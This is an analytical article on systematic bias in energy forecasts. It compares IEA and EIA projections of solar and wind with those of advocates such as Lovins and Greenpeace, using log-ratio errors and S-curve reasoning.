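# Forecast bias in the energy transition and in AI adoption

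## What did energy forecasters try to predict, and how is bias told from bad luck?

For about two decades, official energy agencies projected far less solar power than the world went on to build. Advocates of renewable energy erred in the other direction, describing near-term shares of the energy supply that renewables did not reach.

Energy agencies and advocates were mostly predicting different things. The agencies' best-known misses concern amounts of equipment, such as the solar panels installed in a year, while the advocates' misses mostly concern shares of an economy's total fuel use or electricity generation. Temperament may also explain some of the gap, if officials are cautious and campaigners are hopeful. The distinction between amounts and shares matters to anyone who wants to use the energy record as a guide to other forecasts, such as how fast people and firms will adopt artificial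 intelligence.

### The forecasters

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, in 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis. The IEA publishes a World Energy Outlook every year and, when announcing the *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), called the series the most authoritative of its kind. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, publishes the Annual Energy Outlook, which covers American energy production, consumption and prices. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) count both agencies' projections among the most influential in the world in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*.

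Oil companies also publish outlooks. Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington, compares many outlooks in its *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), including scenarios from the IEA, bp, Equinor, ExxonMobil and TotalEnergies. The International Energy Forum (IEF), an organisation of energy-producing and energy-consuming countries, drew on 14 sources and more than 30 scenarios for its *Outlooks Comparison Report 2026* (2026).

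Campaigners and visionaries also described possible energy futures. Greenpeace, the environmental group, published detailed scenarios of a world running largely on renewables. The American physicist Amory Lovins contrasted large fossil and nuclear plants with a path of efficiency and small renewable sources in his 1976 article *Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?*. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen, 2021) counts that article among the works that moved renewable energy from science fiction into public debate.

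Göke and colleagues also sort scenarios by purpose. A scenario describes a future that its authors may consider probable, merely possible or desirable. Government agencies mostly publish the probable kind, and they tend to stay close to political consensus because they need to be credible. Campaign groups and companies want to shift policy in their favor, so their scenarios more often describe a future they would like. If that is right, it is a little unfair to compare a Greenpeace scenario with an IEA one and call the campaigners worse forecasters, since the two were written for different purposes.

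Agencies defend missed numbers by distinguishing projections from forecasts. A forecast is what its author expects to happen, while a projection is what a model yields if stated assumptions hold. A reference case is an official body's baseline projection, usually based on laws already in force. The IEA insists that no scenario in its Outlook is a forecast. One of them, the Current Policies Scenario, starts from a snapshot of existing rules and takes a cautious view of how fast new technology can spread (IEA, *Context and scenario design*). The EIA likewise explains in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) that its reference case leaves laws unchanged and lets tax credits expire on schedule. Whether this excuses a miss is disputed, but users often ignore the distinction. Kaack and colleagues knowingly treat the reference case as a best estimate. The IEA does also make forecasts,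 and in its latest renewables study it expects 3.6 terawatts (3,600 gigawatts) of new solar between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*).

### Capacity, generation and share

Capacity is the most a plant can produce at one moment, measured in gigawatts (GW). A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about 1 GW. Annual additions are the new capacity installed in a year. Generation is the electricity produced, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). One GW running at full capacity all year would generate 8.76 TWh. A solar farm in a moderately sunny place produces perhaps 15 percent of that, about 1.3 TWh per GW, while a reactor running 90 percent of the time produces 7.9 TWh. It therefore takes about 6 GW of solar to match the annual generation of 1 GW of nuclear power. The world added 110 GW of battery storage in 2025, according to IEA's *Global energy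 demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. That is more than the largest amount of gas capacity ever added in a year, but batteries generate no electricity.

Shares are harder because they need a denominator. A share of electricity is simple enough, but a share of primary energy depends on how statisticians count. Primary energy is energy before conversion, such as the heat in coal rather than the electricity generated from it. A typical coal plant turns about 40 percent of that heat into electricity and loses the rest as waste heat, but the statistics count all of it. A solar panel has no comparable waste heat. Some statisticians count its output as it is, while others scale it up to the fuel a fossil plant would have needed to generate the same electricity.

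A hypothetical country generates 80 TWh of electricity from coal and 20 TWh from solar, and burns another 300 TWh of oil and gas in cars and boilers. Solar supplies 20 percent of its electricity. The coal plants burn 200 TWh of coal, so primary energy totals 520 TWh and solar's share of it is 3.8 percent. If statisticians instead count solar as 50 TWh, the amount of coal needed to generate the same electricity, the total becomes 550 TWh and solar's share rises to 9.1 percent, though solar output is unchanged.

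The EIA notes that some of its historical series no longer match the starting points of its old projections, partly because it changed how it converts renewable output into heat units. Estimates for the same year can also differ considerably. For 2025, *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), from the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition that favours a faster transition, puts clean electricity at about 40 percent of new energy demand. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that the IEA puts low-emissions sources at nearly 60 percent. The two bodies may be counting different sources, converting them differently, or both. A forecast of the clean share of growth could therefore look right against one figure and badly wrong against the other.

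### Why fast growth can look small

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve: slowly at first in absolute terms, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. Researchers call the process diffusion. The simplest version is the logistic curve,

share at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is the ceiling, m the year when the technology reaches half of it, and r roughly the early growth rate. At any moment the growth rate is r × (1 − share/K). It is close to r while the share is tiny, half of r at the midpoint and almost nothing near the top.

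The ceiling, K, is hard for a forecaster to estimate early on. Suppose solar has 0.5 percent of supply and r is 40 percent a year. Solar is now growing at 39.6 percent a year if the ceiling is 50 percent of supply, and at 36 percent if the ceiling is 5 percent. One bad year for subsidies would hide that difference, even though solar's eventual share is ten times as large in the first case.

A component can grow quickly for years, with no ceiling in sight, while its share of the system stays small. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), noted that solar energy had grown 42.5 percent a year from 1983 to 2013 and still supplied only about 0.22 percent of the world's primary energy, while total consumption grew 2.6 percent a year. Extending both trends gave solar a 20 percent share in 2027, which they offered only as an extrapolation. At those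 rates the share grows tenfold every seven years, so around 2021 an enthusiast could have pointed to some twelvefold growth in seven years, and a sceptic to a share of about 2 percent.

Wind and solar will not reach 20 percent of energy use on time. Together they supplied nearly 15 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, by RFF's figures, and electricity is only part of energy use. Existing plants also slow the transition, since a country that builds only clean power stations for a decade can still run its old coal plants.

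Göke and colleagues report that the world's consumption of renewable primary energy quadrupled between 1980 and 2019, while its share went from 6.7 to 11.4 percent. Total energy use must therefore have more than doubled. In Germany the renewable share rose from 1.4 to 17 percent.

### Measuring a miss

Measuring a miss as a percentage of the forecast is misleading. Outcomes can exceed a forecast by any percentage but fall short by at most 100 percent, because installations can't be negative. Suppose an agency forecasts 50 GW of additions and builders install 200 GW, which is 300 percent above the forecast. Next time, the agency forecasts 200 GW and builders install 50 GW, which is 75 percent below. The average miss is +112.5 percent, which looks like a strong habit of forecasting too low, even though the agency was wrong by a factor of four once in each direction.

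Signed error, ln(outcome / forecast), fixes this. The first miss is ln(200/50) = +1.39, the second is ln(50/200) = −1.39, and they average to zero. A positive value means the forecast was too low. An error of +0.10 means the outcome was about a tenth above the forecast, +0.69 means it was double and +1.10 triple. For scale, RMI, a clean-energy research group that Lovins co-founded, finds in *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* that solar, wind and electric cars have spread up to two to three times as fast as in the IEA's 2019 current-policies case.

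Dividing by the outcome instead of the forecast creates the opposite problem. The mean absolute percentage error, the usual measure in business, divides this way, so the error of a forecast that is too low cannot exceed 100 percent. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation* (Tofallis, 2015) shows that a firm choosing among methods by this measure will systematically pick those that predict too little. Tofallis recommends the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome. Kaack and colleagues use this measure for prices, so a positive error in their paper means the forecast was too high.

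The logarithm also makes the link between components and shares exact. A share is a component divided by a total, so

error in the share = error in the component − error in the total.

If solar output is double the forecast (+0.69) and total energy use is 10 percent below its forecast (−0.11), the error in solar's share is +0.80. If an advocate forecasts solar output perfectly but expects total energy use to be half what it turns out to be, the error in the share is −0.69, because the forecast share was twice the real one. Lovins's path relied on efficiency as well as renewables, and any share forecast of that kind depends partly on total demand.

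The measure cannot handle zero or negative outcomes. For example, American net imports of natural gas fell towards zero and then turned negative as the country became an exporter. The EIA had to explain why its average percentage error for that line had shot up, and a logarithm would have been undefined there. The measure also does not account for how far ahead a forecast was made, though a miss of +0.69 after two years is much worse forecasting than the same miss after twenty.

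### Bias or bad luck

All forecasters make errors, but *Gas-Market Forecasts*, a Public Utilities Fortnightly article about the EIA, calls a bias systematic when the forecasts err repeatedly in the same direction. The first step is therefore to count how many forecasts were too high and how many too low, as the EIA has long done with its own. In an older edition of its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, 51 percent of projections of domestic crude oil production were too high, about what chance would produce. In the *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014*, 93.3 percent of projections of energy intensity, the energy the economy uses per dollar of output, were too high, which is hard to attribute to luck.

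But the count is easy to misuse, because forecasts from successive years are not independent. Suppose an agency publishes an outlook every January from 2000 to 2007, each with a forecast of energy use in 2010, and the 2008 financial crisis makes all eight forecasts too high. Eight fair coins land on the same side only once in 128 tries, so a careless analyst would conclude that the agency was biased, even though all eight errors came from a single event that the agency could not have taken into account in any of those editions.

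Forecasts published after the surprise give better evidence of bias. If forecasters who have the surprise in their data miss in the same direction again, for years that the earlier forecasts did not cover, bad luck is a poor explanation. Predictable revisions are also evidence, because if an outsider can guess the direction of the next revision from the last several, the forecaster is leaving information unused. Göke and colleagues point out that the IEA's Outlook repeatedly raised its solar estimates over a decade and still came in low. They also note that it is hard to tell a passing deviation from a lasting trend as it happens.

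The EIA's record on total energy use reflects both bias and bad luck. Its Retrospective shows projected consumption above actual consumption across its editions since 2005. The agency attributes this partly to the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, which were one-off shocks, and partly to new efficiency laws. The second cause recurs because the reference case excludes new laws by design, while Congress and regulators kept producing them.

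A long run of errors in one direction may not last. RFF's summary of its researchers' study, *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, describes a persistent tendency over 22 years to underestimate energy demand. The study put this at about 2 percent a year after allowing for errors in economic growth, oil prices and weather. The comparison with the later record is therefore not exact, but the bias has clearly switched to overestimating demand. Projections for crude oil missed about equally in both directions until shale drilling took off, and then a long run of them were too low.

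Kaack and colleagues tested whether past bias can help correct new projections. They took the EIA's outlooks from 2003 to 2014 and adjusted each by the median of earlier errors. This made the projections worse for most of the 18 quantities; the exceptions were coal production and household energy use. Assuming no change from the latest figure was more accurate than the EIA's projections for 10 of the 18, which they attribute to trends turning during that decade. They also warn that some thirty yearly editions make a very small sample. Joseph DeCarolis, then the EIA's administrator, conceded that nobody knows whether the past errors the agency uses to build its uncertainty ranges apply to the future (Hennick 2025, *The role of modeling in the energy transition*).

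Comparing errors across quantities also helps identify their cause. An official distaste for renewables could explain why the EIA's forecasts were too low for wind and solar, but not why they were also too low for shale gas and oil. Distaste for clean energy also would not explain the pattern described in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026). The energy models it describes gave too little room to solar and batteries but, in the same years, gave a prominent place to biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture, whose deployment faces obstacles that the models only partly represent.

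## How far off were the official projections of solar power?

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, made the IEA's record of solar projections famous with a chart. A steep line shows how much solar capacity the world added each year. Other lines, one for each edition of the World Energy Outlook, branch off from it and run almost flat for the next two decades. Each edition projected that annual additions would stay near their latest level, but additions then rose, and the next edition repeated the projection from the higher level.

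Complaints about this go back at least to 2014, when de Vos and de Jager remarked in *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables* that scenario builders do not much like looking back. Evans (2021) drew a similar chart of the 2009 to 2020 Outlooks in *‘Exceptional new normal’*, for the climate news site Carbon Brief. The newest version, in Hannam's *Chart of the Day* (November 2026), accompanied a new book on the agency's underestimates.

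The flat lines do not mean that solar power stops growing. They show annual additions, so a world that adds 100 GW every year has 1,000 GW more after a decade. They do mean that the solar industry stops growing, and that panel factories sell no more in the tenth year than in the first. If actual additions instead rise by a fraction g every year, a flat projection made today will have a signed error, h years from now, of

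h × ln(1 + g).

With growth of 20 percent a year, the outcome is about 2.5 times the projection after five years and six times after ten.

The test by Kaack and colleagues showed that assuming no change can be a reasonable way to forecast. It works well enough for quantities that drift up and down, but it produces forecasts that are too low for a quantity that grows nearly every year.

### Forecasts that have come due

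The IEA's annual renewables report, unlike the Outlook, gives the agency's expectations for the next five or six years, but its errors follow the same pattern as the Outlook's.

*How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans, 2016) tracks the agency's forecasts for 2016. In 2013 the IEA expected the world to add 132 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds in 2016, and in 2015 it lowered that forecast to 124 GW. After the world added a record 153 GW in 2015, the IEA raised its 2016 forecast to 148 GW, still a fall from the previous year. It expected further falls to 134 GW in 2017 and 131 GW in 2018. By the IEA's own count, additions reached about 280 GW in 2020, more than twice the 131 GW that its forecast implied if additions stayed flat after 2018.

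Christian Breyer, a professor of solar economy in Finland, told Evans that the IEA had been assuming a flat market for 20 years and that "even my grandmother would not believe this". Tim Buckley, of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, predicted that the agency would have to raise its forecasts again the following year. The IEA had partly conceded the point by adding an "accelerated case" to its report, in which the world would add 1,061 GW by 2021, 29 percent more than in the main forecast, if governments improved grids, kept policy steady and made finance cheaper.

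The IEA forecast renewables' share of electricity much more accurately. In the same 2016 report, it expected renewables to supply 28 percent of the world's electricity in 2021. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years* (Gabbatiss, 2022) gives the outcome as 28.7 percent, a signed error of +0.02. Most renewable electricity in those years still came from hydropower, much of it from old dams, so even a large error in forecasting new solar panels could not change the total much.

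In May 2020 the agency expected the pandemic to hit renewable construction hard, but the disruption was mostly limited to the first quarter. A year later, Evans reported, its forecast of wind and solar growth in 2021 was nearly 40 percent higher. The new figures exceeded even the accelerated case it had published six months earlier.

Gabbatiss compared the forecasts for 2022 to 2026 in three editions of the renewables report. The 2020 edition forecast additions of 1,092 GW, and the 2021 edition forecast 1,496 GW. The 2022 edition raised the forecast by another 424 GW, which the IEA called its largest upward revision ever.

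That period is nearly over, so we can work out roughly how the three editions did. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* puts expected additions in 2026–2031 at about 4,770 GW, 57 percent more than in 2020–2025, which implies that the world added about 3,040 GW in those six years. Subtracting 280 GW for 2020 and a similar amount for 2021 leaves about 2,480 GW for 2022–2025. The IEA expects renewable additions to fall by 11 percent in 2026, according to Øvrebø (2026) in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. The 2025 figure was 800 GW in the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), so 2026 should bring about 710 GW and the five-year total to about 3,200 GW.

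| Edition of the IEA's renewables report | Forecast for 2022–2026 | Signed error | Years from publication to mid-2024 | Error per year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 GW | +1.1 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 2021 | 1,496 GW | +0.8 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 2022 | 1,920 GW | +0.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The error halved between the 2020 and 2022 editions, but the time between publication and the forecast period more than halved as well. The agency's error per year ahead was therefore about the same after its largest revision as before it. The revision mostly updated the forecast to reflect what had already happened.

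Bad luck can explain at least part of the IEA's error in the first two editions. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, fossil fuel prices soared, and governments passed new policies that the agency could not have foreseen in 2021. But its staff knew about the energy crisis and the new policies when they wrote the 2022 edition, and the outcome still looks likely to be about 1.7 times their projection.

### Thirty years of Outlooks

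*Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, a 2025 study by Gabriel Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland, is the most thorough check of the Outlook itself. It covers every edition from 1993 to 2022, including both the business-as-usual scenarios and the normative ones, in which modellers start from a goal such as net-zero emissions and work out a route to it. In a column for pv magazine, Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, who also spoke to Evans, say that the IEA projected total energy demand largely correctly but greatly underestimated wind and above all solar power, as Hoekstra had also found in 2019.

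Both findings can be true because solar was a small part of the total for most of that time. Even in 2025 it supplied only a little over 8 percent of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). If an old Outlook had projected a third of that share, its solar figure would have been wrong by a factor of three, but the other power stations in the scenario would only have had to supply another 5 or 6 percent of the world's electricity to make up the difference.

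Even the IEA's most ambitious scenario for solar was too low. Of all the scenarios in Outlooks from 1993 to 2022, the 2022 edition's route to net-zero emissions by 2050 had the highest solar capacity. Its annual solar additions peak at 657 GW in 2040 and then decline. BloombergNEF (BNEF), an energy research firm, counts 655 GW of additions in 2025, so the world reached or nearly reached the scenario's peak 15 years early. Cautious assumptions about existing laws cannot explain the gap, since the modellers could assume whatever policies net zero required.

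Lopez, Keiner and Breyer have a stake in the argument because their university produces scenarios of a world that runs entirely on renewable energy. One of these has 63.4 TW of solar panels supplying 69 percent of primary energy, against 15.5 TW and 18 percent in the IEA's net-zero scenario. Their historical finding does not depend on these scenarios, because anyone can compare an old Outlook with what people built. In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke calls the study important and argues that scenarios need some plausibility to be useful, even though they are not forecasts. The researchers' own forecasts could still be wrong. They expect the world to add 1 TW of solar a year at some point between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3 TW a year during the 2030s.

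### How much solar did the world add in 2025?

Estimates of the solar capacity added worldwide in 2025 range from 605 GW to nearly 700 GW. The IEA's figure was 605 GW in April 2026, but by November, Øvrebø reports, it was using 634 GW. BNEF estimates 655 GW. SolarPower Europe, the industry's European association, estimates 664 GW, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The IEA's own photovoltaic research programme, IEA PVPS (2026), puts the total at nearly 700 GW, as does *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) by the European Commission researcher Jäger-Waldau.

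Most of the spread seems to come from whether capacity is measured in direct current (DC) or alternating current (AC). Panels produce DC, and inverters turn it into the AC that the grid uses. Developers usually install more panel capacity than the inverters can pass on, because panels rarely run at full output. A solar farm with 130 MW of panels and 100 MW of inverters therefore has a capacity of 130 MW in DC but 100 MW in AC.

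China, which makes up well over half of the market, reports solar capacity in AC, at least for its large solar farms. Its official figure for 2025 was 315 GW. TaiyangNews, a solar trade publication, reports that IEA PVPS estimates the DC equivalent at about 350 to 415 GW, depending on the ratio of panel to inverter capacity that its analysts assume. Converting China's figure to DC can therefore add up to 100 GW to the world total.

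Some panels also never reach the official statistics. In November 2026 the IEA wrote about "missing" solar panels, which appear in Chinese customs data as exports to developing countries but not in those countries' installation figures. EcoPortal's *La AIE detecta una brecha masiva entre la importación de paneles solares* (2026) reports the agency's explanation that households and businesses with unreliable power install small systems themselves, and no grid operator records them. Traders also re-export some panels to other countries to avoid tariffs, so counting every imported panel as installed would give too high a number. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) likewise estimates more solar in Pakistan than the government reports.

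These off-grid systems matter a great deal in the countries concerned, but they explain little of the gap between the world totals. The IEA expects nearly 80 GW of them to be added in 2026–2031, two and a half times as much as in 2020–2025. That implies about 32 GW in 2020–2025, or some 5 GW a year, while the lowest and highest counts for 2025 differ by about 95 GW.

That gap equals a signed error of 0.15. If a forecaster uses one count and a critic checks the forecast against another, inverters may explain a miss of that size. The IEA's misses on renewables in the early 2020s were three to seven times as large.

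### Who else was wrong?

Jenny Chase, BNEF's lead solar analyst, and her colleagues acknowledged in November 2026 that most solar analysts had seriously underestimated growth for almost two decades, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). Evans had already noted in 2016 that many organisations besides the IEA were missing this growth. BNEF sells its forecasts to companies that want to know what will happen, and it has no rule that it must assume laws stay unchanged. That makes it hard to blame the whole error on an official body's timidity or conventions.

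The critics were better at predicting direction. In 2016, Buckley predicted only that the IEA's next revision would be upwards, and the IEA kept revising upwards.

Lately BNEF's forecasts have been too high instead of too low. In early 2025 it thought the world might install as much as 700 GW that year, according to pv magazine. By its own count the total was 655 GW, an error of −0.07 against the top of its range. In December 2025 it forecast 649 GW for 2026, with a margin of error of about 65 GW. Its latest figure for 2026, from 30 November, is 556 GW. If that holds, the error will be −0.15, well outside the margin.

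BNEF did say in late 2025 that 2026 might be the first year of decline in two decades, and pv magazine's *Global solar demand on track for first annual decline in two decades* (2026) reported in June that this looked likely. But BNEF had expected a drop of about 1 percent and now expects 15 percent. BalticWind.EU reports that SolarPower Europe forecast 612 GW, which was somewhat closer, but SolarPower Europe made that forecast well into the year.

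### Has the bias ended?

The IEA first changed direction in October 2025. It cut its forecast of renewable additions up to 2030 by 5 percent, to 4,600 GW, and solar accounted for more than 70 percent of the reduction, according to S&P Global (2025). The IEA's *Renewable electricity* attributes the cut mainly to policy. The agency lowered its forecast for the United States by almost half, because Congress was ending tax credits early and the Trump administration was restricting permits. It lowered its forecast for China by 5 percent, or 129 GW.

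A 5 percent cut is tiny next to earlier misses of +0.5 or more. A downward revision also doesn't show that the earlier forecast was too high; whether it was depends on how much solar people go on to build. As late as September 2026, the ETC reported that solar installations had again far exceeded previous forecasts.

In the newest edition, *Renewables 2026*, the IEA expects solar additions to drop from 634 GW in 2025 to 547 GW in 2026, then grow slowly to 632 GW in 2030, almost exactly the 2025 level. Its total for 2026–2031 is 3.6 TW, or 600 GW a year. About 2 TW of that would come from large solar farms, as Touriño Jacobo reports, and most of the rest from roofs and other small systems. Like the earlier forecasts on Hoekstra's chart, this one dips and then stays roughly flat.

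This time, though, the first-year dip is real. In June 2025 China stopped paying fixed prices for new solar power and made developers compete in auctions. Developers rushed to finish projects before the change, then slowed down. *China's Solar Boom Hits A Wall As Industry Losses Mount* (Slav, 2026) cites official additions of 72 GW in the first half of 2026, down from 212 GW in the first half of 2025. BNEF expects China to install 37 percent less in 2026 than in 2025, and the rest of the world to install more.

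Part of the fall comes from panels that went up in early 2025 but would otherwise have gone up later. BNEF's figures for 2025 and 2026 average about 605 GW a year, slightly above the roughly 595 GW that SolarPower Europe counted for 2024, so additions seem to be levelling off rather than collapsing. BNEF describes the decline as the first in two decades, but GlobalData, another research firm, expects the first since 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). If additions did dip in 2018, they later grew several times over.

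The case for a lasting slowdown rests on market saturation. Chase and her colleagues point to large markets where grid operators increasingly have to switch off solar farms at midday, when power sells for very little, and where governments are slowing construction in response. Growth was already slowing before the Chinese reform took full effect. SolarPower Europe put it at 85 percent in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025. Evans acknowledged in 2016 that the IEA's flat projection might one day prove right, because growth along an S-curve eventually levels off.

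A logistic S-curve gives a rough check on the IEA's forecast. On such a curve, annual additions peak when total capacity reaches half its ceiling. The IEA counts about 2,800 GW of solar at the end of 2025, so if additions peaked that year, the ceiling would be about 5,600 GW. But the IEA forecasts about 6,400 GW in 2031, with additions still near their record. It therefore expects a long plateau in annual additions, not the decline that follows the midpoint of a simple S-curve. It also expected a plateau when the market was a small fraction of today's size.

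Other forecasters see more growth by the end of the decade.

| Forecaster | Solar additions expected in 2030 | Signed error of the IEA's figure if this forecaster is right |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 632 GW | 0 |
| BNEF | 658 GW | +0.04 |
| SolarPower Europe | about 864 GW | +0.31 |
| Lopez, Keiner and Breyer | 1,000 GW by 2030 at the latest | +0.46 |

In mid-2025, BNEF's figure for 2030 was more than 200 GW higher than the one in the table, and about the same as SolarPower Europe's current figure.

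A shrinking market can also show whether the IEA's forecasters were pessimistic about solar or were holding on to the latest number. Either would make their forecasts too low in a growing market. In a shrinking market, pessimism would still make them too low, but holding on to the latest number would make them too high. Early evidence from China favours the second explanation. The IEA cut its Chinese forecast by 5 percent in 2025, and in November 2026 it cut its figure for Chinese renewable growth in 2026–2030 by another 5 percent, with solar accounting for almost all of the cut.

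BNEF has also revised its forecasts repeatedly in one direction, and at a faster pace. In December 2025 it forecast that China would install 341 GW of solar in 2026, then cut that to about 311 GW in August, 271 GW in October and 243 GW at the end of November. Someone who bet each time that the next forecast would be lower would have won three times in a row, just as Buckley would have won by betting on higher ones.

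## What did advocates of renewable energy get wrong, and what did they get right?

Advocates were much better at predicting single technologies than whole energy systems. Their most famous claims are all about systems, and Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scientist who studies the history of energy, collected three of them in Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* (2014). By his account, Amory Lovins claimed in 1976 that small, decentralised renewable sources would supply 33 percent of America's energy by 2000. In July 2008 Al Gore, the former US vice president, said that completely repowering the country's electricity supply within a decade was "achievable, affordable and transformative". In November 2009 the American researchers Mark Jacobson and Mark Delucchi published a plan for running the whole world on renewables within two decades.

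Gore's decade ended in 2018, when renewables generated about 17 percent of American electricity. Nuclear power generated about 19 percent and should probably count too, because he had also allowed for other carbon-free sources. Together they supplied 36 percent, up from about 29 percent in 2008. The signed error is −1.0.

Jacobson and Delucchi's plan has four years left but is plainly out of reach. In 2024 the IEA forecast that modern renewables would supply nearly 20 percent of the world's final energy in 2030, up from 13 percent in 2023. Final energy is the energy that reaches users, after losses in power stations and refineries. If the IEA is right, the signed error will be about −1.6.

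Gore, Jacobson and Delucchi described what a determined country or world could do, which may or may not count as forecasting. The same goes for Lovins, whose original article differs somewhat from Smil's summary of it.

### What Lovins drew in 1976

In *Energy Strategy*, Lovins (1976) charted a "soft path" of efficiency and small renewables, in which renewables supplied a third of American energy by 2000. He did not write that this would happen, and he warned in a footnote that the proportions were "only indicative and illustrative". He did think the growth in the chart was realistic if renewables had aggressive support. Forty years later, in *trip down soft energy path*, he described the article as having added an alternative vision to the debate.

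He did make some checkable statements. He wrote that, starting in the 1990s, soft technologies would produce more useful energy than even the most hopeful federal estimates projected for nuclear power. The chart also shows soft technologies meeting virtually all of America's energy needs in 2025, when fossil fuels in fact still met roughly four-fifths of them.

Lovins was accurate about total demand, however. The United States was using about 75 quadrillion British thermal units (quads) of primary energy a year when he wrote, and most official projections for 2000 ranged from 130 to 170 quads. Lovins's figure was about 95. According to Smil, Americans used 97.3 quads in 2011 and about as much in 2000. Against the 2011 figure, Lovins's signed error is +0.02, while those of the official projections range from −0.29 to −0.56.

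Nearly all of Lovins's error in forecasting the renewable share came from supply rather than demand. He projected that renewables would supply a third of 95 quads, or about 31 quads, in 2000. In 2011, eleven years later, renewables of every kind supplied 9.1 quads, or 9.4 percent of the total. Subtracting the demand error of +0.02 from the supply error of −1.23 gives a share error of about −1.26. Even this comparison favors Lovins, because most of the 9.1 quads came from hydroelectric dams and burning wood. Wind, solar and modern biofuels supplied only 3.35 percent of the total.

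Lovins also did not expect much from photovoltaic panels, which later took off. He listed cheap panels among the "exotic" methods that a solar economy could do without, and put his hopes in solar heating, wind machines, and alcohol fuels made from farm and forestry waste. He calculated that a fuel-alcohol industry 10 to 14 times the size of America's breweries and wineries could replace about a third of the country's petrol.

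The officials Lovins was attacking did at least as badly in forecasting nuclear power, the technology they favoured. By his account, their plans implied 450 to 800 reactors in the United States by 2000. The country had about 100, a signed error of between −1.5 and −2.0. Both sides expected several times too much of their preferred technology, and Lovins got demand right, so it is hard to see the officials as the more realistic side.

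### Greenpeace's numbers for solar and wind

The best-documented case is a study that Greenpeace published in September 2015 with two industry associations, the Global Wind Energy Council and SolarPower Europe. Teske, Pregger and colleagues (2015), in *Energy [R]evolution*, describe two routes away from fossil fuels and nuclear power. Renewables supply 83 percent of final energy by 2050 in the basic scenario and all of it in the advanced one. The German Aerospace Center did the modelling. Teske and colleagues call the scenario normative because it starts from carbon dioxide targets, but Greenpeace called earlier editions "our predictions" when they turned out well.

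In 2026, Greenpeace's *The Energy Revolution+10* compared the study's 2015 projections for solar and wind generation in 2025 with actual generation and with the IEA's World Energy Outlook of 2014.

| Generation in 2025 | IEA, 2014 | Greenpeace, 2015 | Outcome | IEA's signed error | Greenpeace's signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 670 TWh | 2,551 TWh | 2,778 TWh | +1.42 | +0.09 |
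| Wind | 1,608 TWh | 3,848 TWh | 3,000 TWh | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| Both | 2,278 TWh | 6,399 TWh | 5,778 TWh | +0.93 | −0.10 |

Greenpeace was much closer than the IEA on both. It calls the outcome for wind "slightly below" its projection, which understates a 22 percent shortfall.

Greenpeace does not specify which IEA scenario it used. The wind figure of 1,608 TWh matches the Current Policies Scenario, the most cautious one in that Outlook. Greenpeace's *Energy [R]evolution* (2015), a summary of the study, gives 1,254 TWh of wind for 2020 and 1,962 TWh for 2030 under current policies, and 1,608 is exactly halfway between them. The solar figure of 670 TWh does not match, because halfway between the summary's 408 and 630 TWh is 519 TWh. It must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the Outlook's central scenario, which also counted policies that governments had only announced. If Greenpeace had used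 519 TWh, the IEA's solar error would have been +1.68. Using the central scenario for wind would probably have made the IEA's wind error slightly smaller. Greenpeace also does not specify whether its own figures for 2025 come from the basic or the advanced scenario.

The study's figures for 2020 cover more technologies. The next table uses its advanced scenario and the IEA's Current Policies figures as the modellers recalculated them. The outcomes are rounded capacity figures for the end of 2020 from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), whose director wrote a foreword to the study.

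| Capacity in 2020 | IEA, current policies | Greenpeace, advanced | Outcome | IEA's signed error | Greenpeace's signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 332 GW | 844 GW | 707 GW | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Wind | 554 GW | 904 GW | 733 GW | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Biomass power | 150 GW | 200 GW | 127 GW | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Geothermal power | 17 GW | 31 GW | 14 GW | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Concentrating solar | 11 GW | 42 GW | 6.5 GW | −0.5 | −1.9 |
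| Ocean energy | 1 GW | 11 GW | 0.5 GW | −0.7 | −3.1 |

Greenpeace expected more than six times as much concentrating solar as the world built and about twenty times as much ocean energy. Concentrating solar plants use mirrors to heat a fluid and drive a turbine, and ocean energy is power from waves and tides. Greenpeace's figures for solar panels and wind in 2020 were also too high, though not by much. Measuring panel capacity in direct current would add some 50 GW to the solar outcome and reduce the error. The basic scenario, with 732 GW, was almost exactly right. Five years later Greenpeace's solar figure was slightly too low.

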